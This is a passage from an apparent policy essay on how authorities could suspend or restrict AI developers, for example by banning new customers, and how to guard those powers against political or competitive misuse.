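Bank regulators can punish a firm without closing it. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after scandals that included opening accounts without customers' consent. Customers kept their accounts, and the restriction lasted until 2025.

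An AI authority could similarly stop a developer from signing new customers. If new customers bring in a fifth of the developer's $500 million annual income, a six-month ban would cost it about $50 million without disconnecting existing customers. The authority should still allow new versions that fix safety faults.

This doesn't help when the model itself is too dangerous to leave running. Large developers should have to prepare for that case by testing fallback models with their most critical customers. This would reduce the harm from a suspension and make the threat of one more believable.

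### Could politicians misuse the power?

A government that can stop a model can also use the threat to extract favours or punish critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that supports AI regulation, complains that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

An article in Lawfare describes a proposal for the industry to regulate itself under government supervision, through a body whose rules would bind all developers of the most advanced models. A developer could appeal the body's decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. This arrangement would keep politicians somewhat removed from individual decisions, but established developers might use the body against a new competitor. The article argues that careful design of the body's governance and supervision can limit this risk.

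Whoever can withdraw authorization should have to publish their criteria, give written reasons, and defend any urgent order before an independent judge within days. If some evidence is too sensitive to publish, the judge should see it in private. Narrow permissions also help, because an official who can only switch off dose advice has much less leverage over a developer than one who can close the whole company.

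These safeguards work only when the authority acts. An official could also misuse the power by sparing a friendly developer after a serious accident, which would leave no order to appeal. The authority should therefore have to publish its reasons for leaving a product on the market after such an accident, and injured patients should be able to challenge that decision.
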